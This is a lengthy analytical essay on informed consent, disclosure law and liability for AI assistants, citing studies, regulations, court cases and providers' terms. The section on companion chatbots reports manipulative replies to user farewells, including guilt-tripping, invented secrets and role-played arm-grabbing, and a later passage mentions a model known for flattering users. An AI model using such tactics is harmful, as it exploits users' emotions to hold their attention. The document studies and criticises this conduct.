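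An employer can also pressure people without stating a threat. Bioethics Today's *Coercion, Power Relations, and the Expectations Patients Bring to Mental Health Treatment* describes an argument by Hempeler and colleagues that clinicians can coerce psychiatric patients without an explicit threat, if the circumstances justify the patients' belief that they face one. Managers in Amazon's cloud division can see engineers' AI use on a dashboard. Hindustan Times reports that this use doesn't count in performance reviews, but that managers consider who is "all-in on AI" when deciding promotions, according to a person familiar with the matter. An engineer who believes she must use AI to get promoted is therefore probably right.

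An employer can require people to use an assistant but can't make them believe its answers. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to each send its assistant at least 200 queries a month. Many stopped at about 200, and 31 percent of all queries were repeated or had nothing to do with work. When the company lowered the target to 100, queries fell by 30 percent, and repeated or unrelated queries made up about nine-tenths of the drop. Some employees had apparently been sending queries just to meet the target, so their usage was not evidence that they relied on the answers.

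### An assistant that is on by default

In October 2025 Australia's consumer regulator sued Microsoft over its home subscriptions to Microsoft 365. Microsoft had added its AI assistant, Copilot, to the subscriptions and raised the yearly price of one plan from A$109 to A$159. The regulator alleged that Microsoft told about 2.7 million subscribers to accept the change or cancel, although they could have kept their old plan without Copilot at the old price. Subscribers allegedly learned about this option only if they began to cancel. Microsoft later apologised for not being clearer and offered refunds.

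Nobody threatened these subscribers, and the sum involved was small. But if the allegation is true, Microsoft manipulated them by hiding an option they might have preferred, and anyone who renewed without knowing about it didn't validly consent to Copilot. Their consent would then be more doubtful than the programmer's consent to her employer's mandate, even though she is under much more pressure, because she at least knows what her employer wants and what may happen if she refuses.

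Other defaults are visible to users but still don't obtain their consent. When Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024, it put generated summaries above many search results and gave users no setting to turn them off, though they could select a filter that showed only links. Someone who looks up a drug and reads the summary has not agreed to take advice from an assistant. This hardly matters for most searches, but for a question about a drug it would be better to let the user choose between the summary and the links.

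### A patient who can't afford a clinician

Kahlon and colleagues describe a 2024 interview study of 19 people who used chatbots for mental health support. One participant said that seeing a human therapist wasn't feasible because of cost and availability. This person's consent can be valid, because the chatbot's provider didn't take a therapist away from them and having the option of a chatbot makes them no worse off. But if they live in a country that could afford to treat them and doesn't, the circumstances of their choice are unjust.

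*Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation* supports this verdict with a similar case from medical research. It argues that a patient's choice to accept a trial's unwelcome conditions can still be voluntary, even if she accepts them only because she is desperate and has no other access to care. *Providing free heroin to addicts participating in research* takes a different approach, on which social circumstances can put controlling pressure on a person even if she keeps her capacity for self-control.

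That view is right that the patient may feel trapped. But if feeling trapped made her consent invalid, a provider that respected consent would have to turn her away, and she would lose the only help she has. It is better to treat her consent as valid and set stricter limits on the provider's terms. Suppose the provider offered free support only to people who let it train models on their conversations. *Highway to (Digital) Surveillance* describes two extreme views of such conditions. On one, any demand for data in return for a benefit is coercive. On the other, the choice is free if the person can refuse without significant harm. Someone with a therapist could refuse fairly easily, but this patient might not be able to refuse without significant harm, so her choice might not be free even on the second view. A provider that knows this and insists on the data anyway is exploiting her.

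### A service that replaces its staff

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, announced that it would close the helpline it had run for more than twenty years. The charity also offered a chatbot called Tessa, though it denied that Tessa was a replacement. At the end of May, before the helpline closed, it withdrew Tessa because a user reported that the chatbot had recommended cutting calories.

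Kiener describes David Zimmerman's view that an offer can coerce if the person making it actively prevents the other from being in a better situation, for example by offering her a badly paid job while keeping her from finding work elsewhere. A service that dismisses its staff removes the person a caller would have reached, whereas the provider of a general assistant hasn't taken away anyone's therapist.

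If a caller has no alternative to a chatbot, whether her consent is valid depends on what the service owes her. A charity that can no longer pay for a helpline probably doesn't owe anyone a human listener, so a caller who then chooses its chatbot consents validly, even if society ought to have funded the helpline. But if a public clinic owes a patient an assessment by a nurse and tells her to use the chatbot or go without, it is threatening to withhold something she has a right to. Her consent would then be invalid, even if the clinic described the chatbot as a new benefit.

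### When users say goodbye

Companion chatbots can put pressure on people in a more personal way. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular companion apps respond when users try to leave. A language model posing as a user exchanged four messages with each chatbot, then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and checked them for emotional manipulation.

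The researchers found tactics to keep users from leaving in 59 percent of PolyBuzz's replies, 57 percent of Talkie's, 31 percent of Replika's, 26.5 percent of Character.ai's and 13.5 percent of Chai's. The average across these five apps was 37.4 percent. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, used none. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies made users feel guilty, hinted at something they would miss, or role-played holding them back.

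No human was actually leaving in these exchanges, although the abstract calls them "real farewells". The study also can't show that the companies planned the replies. Character.ai's users write its characters, for example, so some of the clinginess may come from a user who wanted to write a dramatic boyfriend. This matters for Faden and Beauchamp, who think an influence undermines autonomy only if someone exerts it on purpose. Still, a company that learns about the replies and keeps them because they hold people's attention can't claim they are an accident.

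To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. Participants could leave at once by clicking a prominent button, or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

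| Reply to the farewell | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and says she isn't going | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that she hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
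| "I exist solely for you" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

People stayed because the hint at "one more thing" made them curious or because some of the other replies made them angry enough to argue, not because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, 75 percent repeated that they were leaving, and 43 percent were polite about it.

De Freitas and colleagues report that these tactics increased engagement by up to 14 times, but that figure applies only to the number of messages. The tactic that kept people longest added about 82 seconds on average, compared with an ordinary goodbye. The participants were also paid and had not used the chatbot before, so the experiment can't show how the replies would affect someone who had talked to it every night for a year. In another experiment, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation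 and after fifteen, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on an existing attachment.

The hint was the most effective reply, and people didn't mind it. Companies might drop the arm-grabbing because it annoys customers, but that reason doesn't apply to the hint.

*When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* helps to explain what is wrong with a tactic that people can easily resist. An offer of a million pounds for a sofa may be harder to refuse than a threat of a beating, yet the seller consents only when she accepts the offer, because the offer is a legitimate influence and the threat is not. An AI companion that invents a secret to delay a user who has said goodbye is using an illegitimate influence, even if she can leave with one click. But one such message doesn't make her whole use of the app involuntary.

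### Dependence and lost skills

An assistant could become harder to give up over months even if none of its messages were manipulative. In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI reported a four-week trial in which they randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or with one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with others.

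The figures on length of use don't show that longer use made participants dependent, because participants largely chose how long to talk, and lonely people may have talked more. The random assignments had smaller and less consistent effects. For example, people told to discuss personal matters became slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but tended to be less dependent. A 2026 survey of 20,847 American adults, cited by Kahlon and colleagues, linked more frequent AI use to a roughly 30 percent greater risk of moderate depression, but the depression could be either a cause or a result of the use.

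The evidence about skills is stronger. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with maths practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 did 48 percent better than the control group during practice, but 17 percent worse in a later exam they took without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers mostly avoided this harm. In a 2026 trial by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, against 67 percent for those without one.

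Both trials measured people's failure to learn something new. There is less evidence that people lose skills they already have. A 2025 study of experienced doctors in Poland found that their detection rate for precancerous growths in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent after their clinics introduced AI for some procedures. The software marked suspicious spots on a screen and was not a conversational assistant. Changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

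People can reasonably give up a skill for convenience. A man who has an assistant write all his letters in German may not care whether his German gets worse. But after two years he may be unable to write to his landlord without it, so his continued use is less free than his decision to start. Doctors face a similar problem with sleeping pills that are hard to stop taking. They should warn the patient before she starts and help her reduce the dose gradually if she wants to stop. A provider could warn the man that his German might get worse and let him choose corrections to his own drafts instead of finished letters.

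### Whether users can leave

Volunteers in medical research may normally withdraw at any time without penalty. A user can also close an account whenever she likes, but she may find it difficult to leave. If an assistant has two years of notes about her health and family, she has to explain everything again to its replacement. A provider could make switching easier by letting her export the notes in a form other assistants can read. Habit is harder to deal with, especially if the assistant is built into the e-mail program she opens every morning.

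Nothing a user can download will replace a companion they are attached to. A widower who talks to an assistant every evening can leave without anyone stopping him, but he would lose those conversations. That loss alone doesn't make his reliance involuntary. People also find it painful to leave a choir or a marriage, and they may stay voluntarily because they value what they would lose. It would be different if the provider made leaving more painful, for example by having the companion beg him to stay.

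A provider can withdraw a model that people still rely on. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT without advance notice. Some users mourned GPT-4o as a friend or partner, and many others complained that they had lost a model they worked well with. OpenAI restored it to paying users within days, and chief executive Sam Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, which would be about 800,000 people if ChatGPT had 800 million users. Users protested again, but OpenAI removed the model anyway.

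The protests show that some people cared a great deal about GPT-4o, but not that they had been unable to leave it. Fans also protest when a television company cancels a series. A user's attachment does not oblige a provider to run a model forever, particularly one known for flattering people, but the provider owes users some care when it ends the service. A doctor who stops seeing a patient must normally give reasonable notice and time to find another doctor, and American doctors often give 30 days. Fifteen days' notice was much better than none, but short for someone who had confided in the model for a year.

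### How much freedom is enough

A critic could object that any test strict enough to condemn these practices would also condemn ordinary life. Novelists end chapters on cliffhangers, baristas remember customers' names partly to encourage them to come back, and drivers who rely on satellite navigation forget how to read maps. If influence, convenience or habit made consent invalid, hardly anyone could validly consent to anything.

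But Faden and Beauchamp's definition of informed consent requires only substantial freedom from control. Bloche quotes Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who hold that a patient needs no more independence from controlling influences than someone investing money or choosing a college. *The concept of voluntary consent* adds that a voluntary choice needn't express a person's authentic self. So the widower can consent to his evening conversations even if he wishes he didn't need them.

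A reasonable threshold would treat consent to rely on an AI assistant as involuntary if two conditions hold. First, a provider, deployer or employer used illegitimate pressure, such as threatening to withhold something the user has a right to, hiding an alternative, or playing on her emotions in a way it would be unwilling to admit to her. Second, she would probably have chosen differently without that pressure. Convenience and good arguments don't meet the first condition. If the regulator's account is right, a Microsoft subscriber who would have kept the cheaper plan meets both.

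The companion that invents a secret meets the first condition, but a delay of 82 seconds doesn't show that it meets the second. The provider could test this by removing such replies for a random half of its users and comparing how many people in each half had left after six months. If many more had left in the half without the replies, the provider could no longer assume that everyone in the other half had freely chosen to stay.

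## What disclosure laws require

Recent chatbot laws require much less of providers than informed consent would. Most make providers tell people that they are talking to a machine, which nearly all users of an assistant such as ChatGPT already know. A few also cover advertising or personal data, and general consumer law sometimes applies to an assistant's errors.

### The European rules

The transparency rules in the EU's AI Act have applied since August 2, 2026. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires providers to design assistants so that people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The information must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. Amendments to the Act in July 2026 did not change this duty.

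Under the European Commission's (2026) guidelines, a notice that appears only in the terms and conditions isn't enough to comply, and neither is calling the system an "assistant" or mentioning that it uses a language model. One prominent notice before the first conversation is usually enough. Providers will probably have to repeat it where users are more easily misled or are likely to become attached to the system, such as in health advice, legal help and companion chatbots.

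The exception for obvious cases is narrow. It covers a coding assistant sold only to professional developers, but generally not a system open to the public, whose users may include children or people with cognitive disabilities.

Under the guidelines, the notice is meant to help people make informed decisions about a system's output and avoid relying on it too much. It seems unlikely to do this for the man on warfarin, who already knew he was asking a machine. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a label of this kind did not reduce a chatbot's influence. The notice is more useful on a furniture shop's help page, where a customer might think she is typing to an employee.

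The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their models' limitations for regulators and for companies that build on the models. An airline that builds a chatbot on someone else's model is therefore entitled to learn about the model's weaknesses, but a passenger who relies on the chatbot is not.

Italy's Law 132 of 2025 (Italian Parliament, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*) adds little for users of assistants. It expressly creates no new obligations for AI systems beyond those in the EU's AI Act, but it does require clear and simple explanations of how AI systems process personal data, so that users can learn the risks of sharing their data and object. This requirement does not cover the risk of acting on a wrong answer.

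The Italian law requires more disclosure when a doctor, employer or lawyer uses AI. According to MediaLaws' *Trust at the core*, professionals must tell clients about the AI systems they use in clear, simple and comprehensive language. Squire Patton Boggs' *Italian Law No. 132/2025* calls this duty "quite generic". Even so, a lawyer in Milan who uses an AI assistant to research a tenant's lease must explain this to her. If the tenant asks the same assistant herself, she must be told that it is AI, although no lawyer will check the answer.

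### The American states

Tobey and colleagues found that all twelve state companion-chatbot laws require a clear notice that the user is talking to AI, but the timing varies. New York requires the notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and again every three hours if the conversation continues. Washington's law, which takes effect in January 2027, has no daily cap. Washington's notice must describe the chatbot as "artificially generated and not human" (Buckley, 2026, *Washington State Enacts First-of-Its-Kind Chatbot Disclosure Law*).

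If the widower who talks to his assistant for two hours every evening lived in Washington State, and the assistant counted as a companion under state law, it would have to tell him each evening that it isn't human. His conversations would be too short to trigger the three-hour reminder. Utah's rules for mental-health chatbots would require the notice only before he first used the service, when he asked, and when he returned after a week away.

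Besides labels, all twelve companion laws require providers to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help. Several forbid providers to let their chatbots pose as mental health professionals, and Colorado extends this to dietitians and attorneys. California's 2025 law also requires a notice that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, which comes closer to a warning about risk.

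Other states regulate ordinary commercial chatbots. Maine requires a notice only if a reasonable consumer might take the chatbot for a person, and doesn't specify when the notice must appear, according to a review of state laws published by Mondaq. In Utah, a business normally has to disclose that its chatbot is AI only when a customer clearly asks, but high-risk interactions in regulated occupations require a prominent notice even if nobody asks. Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025) defines regulated occupations as those that need a state licence and come under the Department of Commerce. The stricter rule seems to fit a clinic's chatbot better than a general assistant that happens to answer a medical question.

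Utah's separate law on mental-health chatbots, *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (Utah Legislature, 2025), is the only one of these laws that deals with whose interests shape the answers. The chatbot must label any product advertisement in a conversation and disclose any sponsorship, business affiliation or agreement behind it. The company may not use what someone types to choose or tailor advertisements, except to decide whether to advertise the chatbot itself. It also may not sell users' messages or share them with third parties.

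This law covers a chatbot that talks with users much as a therapist would, if the company claims it can help with a mental health condition or a reasonable person would believe it can. Roughly a quarter of American adults use AI for such help, so a court could conceivably apply the law to a general assistant.

Illinois mostly prohibits AI therapy instead of requiring disclosure. The state's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars anyone from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, and that professional may not let AI communicate therapeutically with clients. Self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy are exempt. A therapist who wants to use AI to help with a recorded session must tell the client in writing what the AI will be used for and get the client's consent.

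The Illinois definition of consent is close to the medical one. Consent must be informed, voluntary, specific and revocable. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count, so clicking "accept" on an assistant's sign-up screen would not be consent. But the definition protects clients of licensed therapists, not people who confide in an assistant on their own.

In the table, a dash means that the law does not require anyone to tell users about that subject.

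| Law | AI status | Limits or errors | Data use | Commercial interests | Test of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | By the first interaction, unless obvious | — | — | — | — |
| Italy, Law 132/2025 | To patients, employees and professionals' clients | — | Risks and the right to object, in plain language | — | — |
| Twelve state companion laws | Yes; some require reminders | California only: may not suit some minors | — | — | — |
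| Maine, consumer chatbots | If a consumer might think it is human | — | — | — | — |
| Utah, consumer chatbots and regulated occupations | On request; unprompted if high-risk | — | — | — | — |
| Utah, mental-health chatbots | Before first use, after a week away, and on request | — | — | Advertisements and the deals behind them | — |
| Illinois, AI therapy | To therapists' clients, in writing | — | — | — | — |

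Twenty-five of the 35 cells in the table are empty, though other laws fill some of the gaps. The GDPR, for example, requires companies to explain how they use personal data. But no law in the table requires a provider to tell adults how often its assistant is wrong or which subjects it handles badly, and none requires anyone to check whether users understood what they read.

These laws cover the other elements of informed consent unevenly. They address capacity mainly through age. The AI Act separately protects voluntariness by banning manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, while the American limits on manipulation mostly protect minors.

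### What the law on deception adds

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect her choices. The test in *Canterbury* also involves materiality, but it requires a surgeon to mention a material risk even if he has said nothing misleading about the operation. A company's duty to speak usually depends on what it has already said or implied.

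The FTC distinguished deceptive silence from unfair silence in *International Harvester* (1984). The company had sold tractors that could spray hot fuel over a driver who opened the tank at the wrong moment. It knew about the danger but didn't properly warn its customers. The FTC held that this silence wasn't deceptive, because a seller can't list every fact that some buyer might be mistaken about. But it found the silence unfair, because the injuries were severe and a warning would have cost little. The FTC could in principle also find it unfair for an AI provider to hide a dangerous fault, but it would have to show substantial injury that users couldn't reasonably avoid and that the benefits of the practice didn't outweigh.

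The FTC has had more success against unsupported claims about what AI products can do. DoNotPay sold a chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". In 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's output was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the limitations of its legal features. In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The FTC said independent testing showed that the tool was only 53 percent accurate on general-purpose text.

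These cases protect people from false claims, but they may also encourage vagueness, because a provider that publishes an error rate takes a legal risk that a competitor that publishes none avoids. If Workado had said only that its tool "can make mistakes", the FTC would have had no figure to challenge.

State law can make companies explain the figures they advertise. In 2024 Texas reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarised patients' records and claimed a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. The state alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it defined and calculated such figures in its marketing. Such explanations would help a customer compare one model's error rate with another's "hallucination rate", but they wouldn't oblige any company to publish either figure.

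European consumer law goes further by forbidding businesses to leave out material information that the average consumer needs to make an informed purchase. The European Commission confirms in its guidelines that these rules apply alongside Article 50. In June 2025, Italy's competition authority used such rules to open a case against the Chinese company DeepSeek for not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot could generate false information. DeepSeek promised clearer warnings, and the authority closed the case without finding a violation.

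DeepSeek's case shows that a regulator can demand a warning about errors without a new AI law. But the authority obtained a more visible general warning, and warnings of that kind have done little in most experiments. The rules also concern commercial decisions, such as whether to pay for an assistant, and the woman with chest pain isn't making one when she decides whether to wait until morning.

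### Enforcement

Most of the chatbot laws are too new to have been enforced much. New York's companion law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026, and most of the others start in 2027. The cases against DoNotPay, Workado, Pieces and DeepSeek all relied on older consumer law. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they run companion chatbots and what they tell users and parents about the risks. The orders were part of a study and didn't accuse the companies of anything.

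The penalties vary widely. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. National authorities will do most of the enforcement, but the EU's AI Office is responsible when one company supplies both the model and the assistant, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. New York can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Utah's mental-health law allows $2,500 per violation, so the total could be large if each user who saw no notice counted as a separate violation.

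In Washington, users will also be able to sue for their actual losses, and Buckley notes that a court may triple the damages up to $25,000. A user who always knew the chatbot was software would find it hard to show that a missing notice caused him any loss.

### Why legislatures ask for so little

Whether a system is AI is a simple fact to disclose. Every provider knows it, it doesn't change with the next model, and an inspector can check for the notice in a minute. A law requiring providers to disclose error rates would also have to specify how to measure them.

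Utah later narrowed its 2024 law, which had required more up-front disclosure. The Standard-Examiner's *Deepfakes, policing, mental health and more* reports that Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored the change, considered the original law too broad in hindsight. Compliance also costs more when each state has its own definitions and timetable. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in a single year. A small company with one companion app may not be able to afford lawyers to read them all, as OpenAI can.

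In the United States, the First Amendment also limits what the government can make companies say. In *Zauderer* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they would owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to disclose the costs. It held that states may require factual and uncontroversial information about a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. A requirement to tell users that a chatbot is AI probably meets this test.

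Courts might strike down requirements for more ambitious notices. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the US Supreme Court blocked a California law that required pregnancy centres without a licence to say so in their advertisements. A billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word statement beside it, in as many as 13 languages. The court thought this too burdensome and found that California hadn't shown a real need for it. An AI provider ordered to print its hallucination rate under every answer would surely cite this case, and could also argue that the figure misleads people.

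States have more room to require disclosures in medicine. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the Supreme Court let Pennsylvania require doctors to give patients certain information before an abortion, because the state was regulating the practice of medicine. The Court has since overruled *Casey* on abortion itself. A state can't easily apply this reasoning to AI providers, because they aren't licensed professionals. The analogy between using an assistant and receiving medical care may therefore be weakest as a legal basis for requiring disclosures.

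Legislators also have reason to worry about warning fatigue. The European Commission tells providers to keep notices proportionate so that people don't start ignoring them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider would predict that a longer notice would get even less attention.

### Why they could ask for more

Notice fatigue is a stronger argument against the existing rules than against better ones. If people can absorb only one sentence, a law shouldn't use it to tell them they are talking to an AI, which is the fact they are most likely to know already. A reminder that nobody is watching the conversation, where that is true, would be just as short. The present notice should stay where people might mistake a chatbot for a person.

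The objection about cost is also weaker for the largest providers, which already test their models before release. A law could require only providers above a certain size to measure, in tests with real users, how often their assistants mislead people about medicines or legal deadlines, and to publish the results. This would remove the advantage that companies now gain by not disclosing these errors. The law would still compel speech, but publishing a report on an agreed test burdens a provider less than putting a warning beside every answer, so the law might be more likely to survive a court challenge.

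Disclosing commercial interests would be easier still. Utah's advertising rule is only a few lines long, and it requires companies to tell users something the company knows and users usually can't see. Its wording doesn't depend on the subject being mental health, so a legislature could extend it to any assistant that recommends products.

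## Whether disclosure moves responsibility from developers to users

The more a provider tells its users about risks, the easier it becomes to blame those users when an answer causes harm. If the man on warfarin sued the provider whose assistant recommended ibuprofen, the provider could argue that it had told him answers can be wrong, that this gave him a fair chance to avoid the harm, and that he should bear the loss because he relied on the answer anyway.

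People accept this argument in other settings. If a council puts up a red flag and a swimmer goes in anyway, few would make the council pay for his injuries. But the flag tells him where and when the sea is dangerous, and he can avoid the danger by staying on the sand.

### Testing the argument

The provider warned the man about mistakes, but not about drug interactions. In most experiments, warnings this general have had little effect on what people do. A provider that wants to rely on its warning should at least have to show that the warning covered the kind of mistake that caused the harm.

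The philosopher T. M. Scanlon discussed the harder question of whether a warning gives people a fair chance in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He imagined city officials who must dig up and move hazardous waste to keep it out of the water supply. The work will release some dangerous chemicals into the air. The officials fence off the site and warn everyone to keep away, but one curious resident goes in to look and breathes in enough to make him ill.

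Scanlon thought a resident's right to complain depends on whether the officials put people in a good enough position to avoid the harm, given how burdensome further protection would have been. He thought the other explanation, that a resident who chooses to take the risk gives up his claim, puts too much weight on the act of choosing. If the officials did enough, a resident who never heard the warning may have no complaint either, although she didn't choose anything.

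On this account, a user of an AI assistant can't complain merely because he skipped the notice. But a user who read every word may still have a complaint if the provider left out a safeguard equivalent to the fence in Scanlon's example. Scanlon's officials also had a good reason to expose people to some danger. A company that moved the waste to save on rent would have owed the residents more.

Residents can keep away from a fenced site and lose almost nothing, but users can't avoid wrong answers in the same way, because wrong answers look like right ones. OpenAI's terms, quoted in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026), require users to "evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness", but people often ask an assistant precisely because they can't do that. To check an answer, the man on warfarin would have to find a pharmacist, which is easy in a pharmacy but hard if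 he is buying his tablets at a petrol station at night.

Some answers are much easier to check than to produce. A programmer can run the code, and a tenant can read the notice clause in her lease. Even then, checking every answer takes away much of the benefit of using an assistant. If one answer in fifty is wrong and each takes five minutes to check, a user who checks all fifty spends over four hours to catch one mistake.

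The claim that he "relied anyway" also leaves out the provider's interest in his reliance. A council gains nothing when swimmers ignore its flag, but a provider needs people to rely on its answers, since few would keep using an assistant whose answers they never acted on. The provider can therefore hardly treat ordinary reliance as a surprising misuse of its product. A user can still be careless, for example by reading "ask a pharmacist first, because this can cause bleeding" and taking the tablets without asking.

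A careless user needn't bear the whole loss, because courts in England and most American states can divide it according to fault. If a user loses £10,000 and a court finds him 30 percent responsible, he recovers £7,000. A good warning might therefore move some of the responsibility to the user and leave the rest with the provider.

### What a patient accepts by consenting

A patient who consents to a laminectomy accepts the risk of paralysis that remains when a competent surgeon takes proper care, but not the risk that the surgeon will operate on the wrong vertebra because he didn't look at the X-ray.

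Hospitals have tried to get patients to accept that risk too. In 1956 Hugo Tunkl entered the UCLA Medical Center, in great pain and under sedation. To be admitted, he had to sign a form that released the hospital from liability for its staff's negligence, provided it had selected them carefully. He later sued over the treatment two doctors had given him. A jury found that he knew, or should have known, what the form meant, but in *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the Supreme Court of California held that the release was invalid.

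Justice Tobriner described the kind of business that can't use such a release. It is suitable for public regulation and offers an important service, often a necessity, to any member of the public who qualifies. It has much more bargaining power than its customers and gives them a standard contract, with no option to pay more for protection against negligence. It also has the customer or his property under its control. A business needn't have all of these features for the rule to apply.

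A general AI assistant has several of the features that led the court in Tunkl to reject a hospital's waiver. Almost anyone can sign up, nobody can negotiate the terms, and legislatures have begun to regulate the service. It is less clear that an assistant is a necessity, or that users are under the provider's control the way a sedated patient is under a surgeon's. California courts have enforced waivers for gyms and skydiving, although since 2007 they have generally refused to enforce releases from gross negligence. Someone who asks for a recipe is more like a gym customer, while someone who asks about chest pain because she can't afford a doctor is closer to the patient in Tunkl. A court might well enforce the same waiver against the first user and not the second.

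A court would also have to decide what counts as negligence. In a surgical malpractice case, other surgeons can identify the moment when their colleague cut the wrong bone. An assistant produces good and bad answers by the same process, so there may be no such moment. The court would instead have to examine the provider's conduct, including whether it tested the assistant on drug interactions, what it found, and whether competitors had already fixed the same fault.

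### When a warning is no substitute for a safer design

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of American product-liability law by the American Law Institute, says that a warning is no substitute for a reasonably safe design. A manufacturer generally has to remove a danger if it can reasonably do so and a warning would leave a significant part of the risk in place.

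In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), a mechanic tried to fit a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel. A label on the tyre warned him never to do this and pictured an explosion throwing a worker into the air. The tyre exploded and injured him severely. The Supreme Court of Texas upheld a verdict against the manufacturer because there was evidence that a safer design that competitors already used would have prevented the explosion.

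That label was far more specific than "can make mistakes", and it still didn't protect the company. By the same reasoning, if asking about other medicines before recommending a painkiller would prevent most of an assistant's dangerous answers with few drawbacks, a notice under the text box shouldn't excuse the provider for leaving the question out. But the injured person normally has to show that a reasonable alternative existed. A provider could reply, sometimes correctly, that constant questions would drive users to a worse assistant, or that a stricter filter would block many safe answers.

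The rule may also not apply, because it covers products, and courts have been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat, and both became so ill that they needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that product-liability law didn't cover the ideas in a book, and that the publisher had no duty to check whether they were true. An AI provider could compare its assistant to the encyclopedia, but Putnam had published someone else's text, whereas a provider trains the system that writes the answers and can change how it behaves.

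The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Companies can't use a contract to exclude or limit their liability under the directive for death, injury or medically recognised psychological harm. The directive's preamble excludes information as such, so courts will have to decide whether an AI assistant's false statement about ibuprofen is a defect in the software or just information.

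### What users accept in the terms

Providers' terms are much broader than *Tunkl* might allow. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined 21 documents containing the terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat as of November 6, 2025. Two of four annotators independently coded each service's terms, and one with experience of legal terms helped resolve disagreements.

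None of the six providers promised accuracy, and all except Google said they supplied the service "as is". All six made users responsible for both inputs and outputs, particularly if a third party complained, and none accepted liability for outputs. Paying customers got the same terms as everyone else. All the providers reserved the right to change the service without notice, so a user who had worked out which answers to trust might have to work this out again.

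The clauses that shift responsibility do different things.

| Clause | Example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty disclaimer | Service supplied "as is" (five of the six services) | Makes it harder to complain about poor quality |
| Duty to check | OpenAI's users must evaluate outputs | Lets the provider blame a user who didn't check |
| Liability cap | Anthropic's total liability is limited to $100 or what the user paid, whichever is greater | Limits compensation even if the provider is at fault |
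| Indemnity | Copilot users must cover Microsoft's losses and legal fees from claims related to their use | Can make the user pay when someone else sues |

The disclaimer and the duty to check at least resemble warnings, but the cap and the indemnity do nothing to help a user avoid harm. If the man on warfarin used a free plan, a cap like Anthropic's would limit his compensation to $100, however badly the provider had behaved, unless the law overrode the cap. As written, Microsoft's terms could require the landlord who asked about his boiler to pay the company's legal costs if his tenant sued it.

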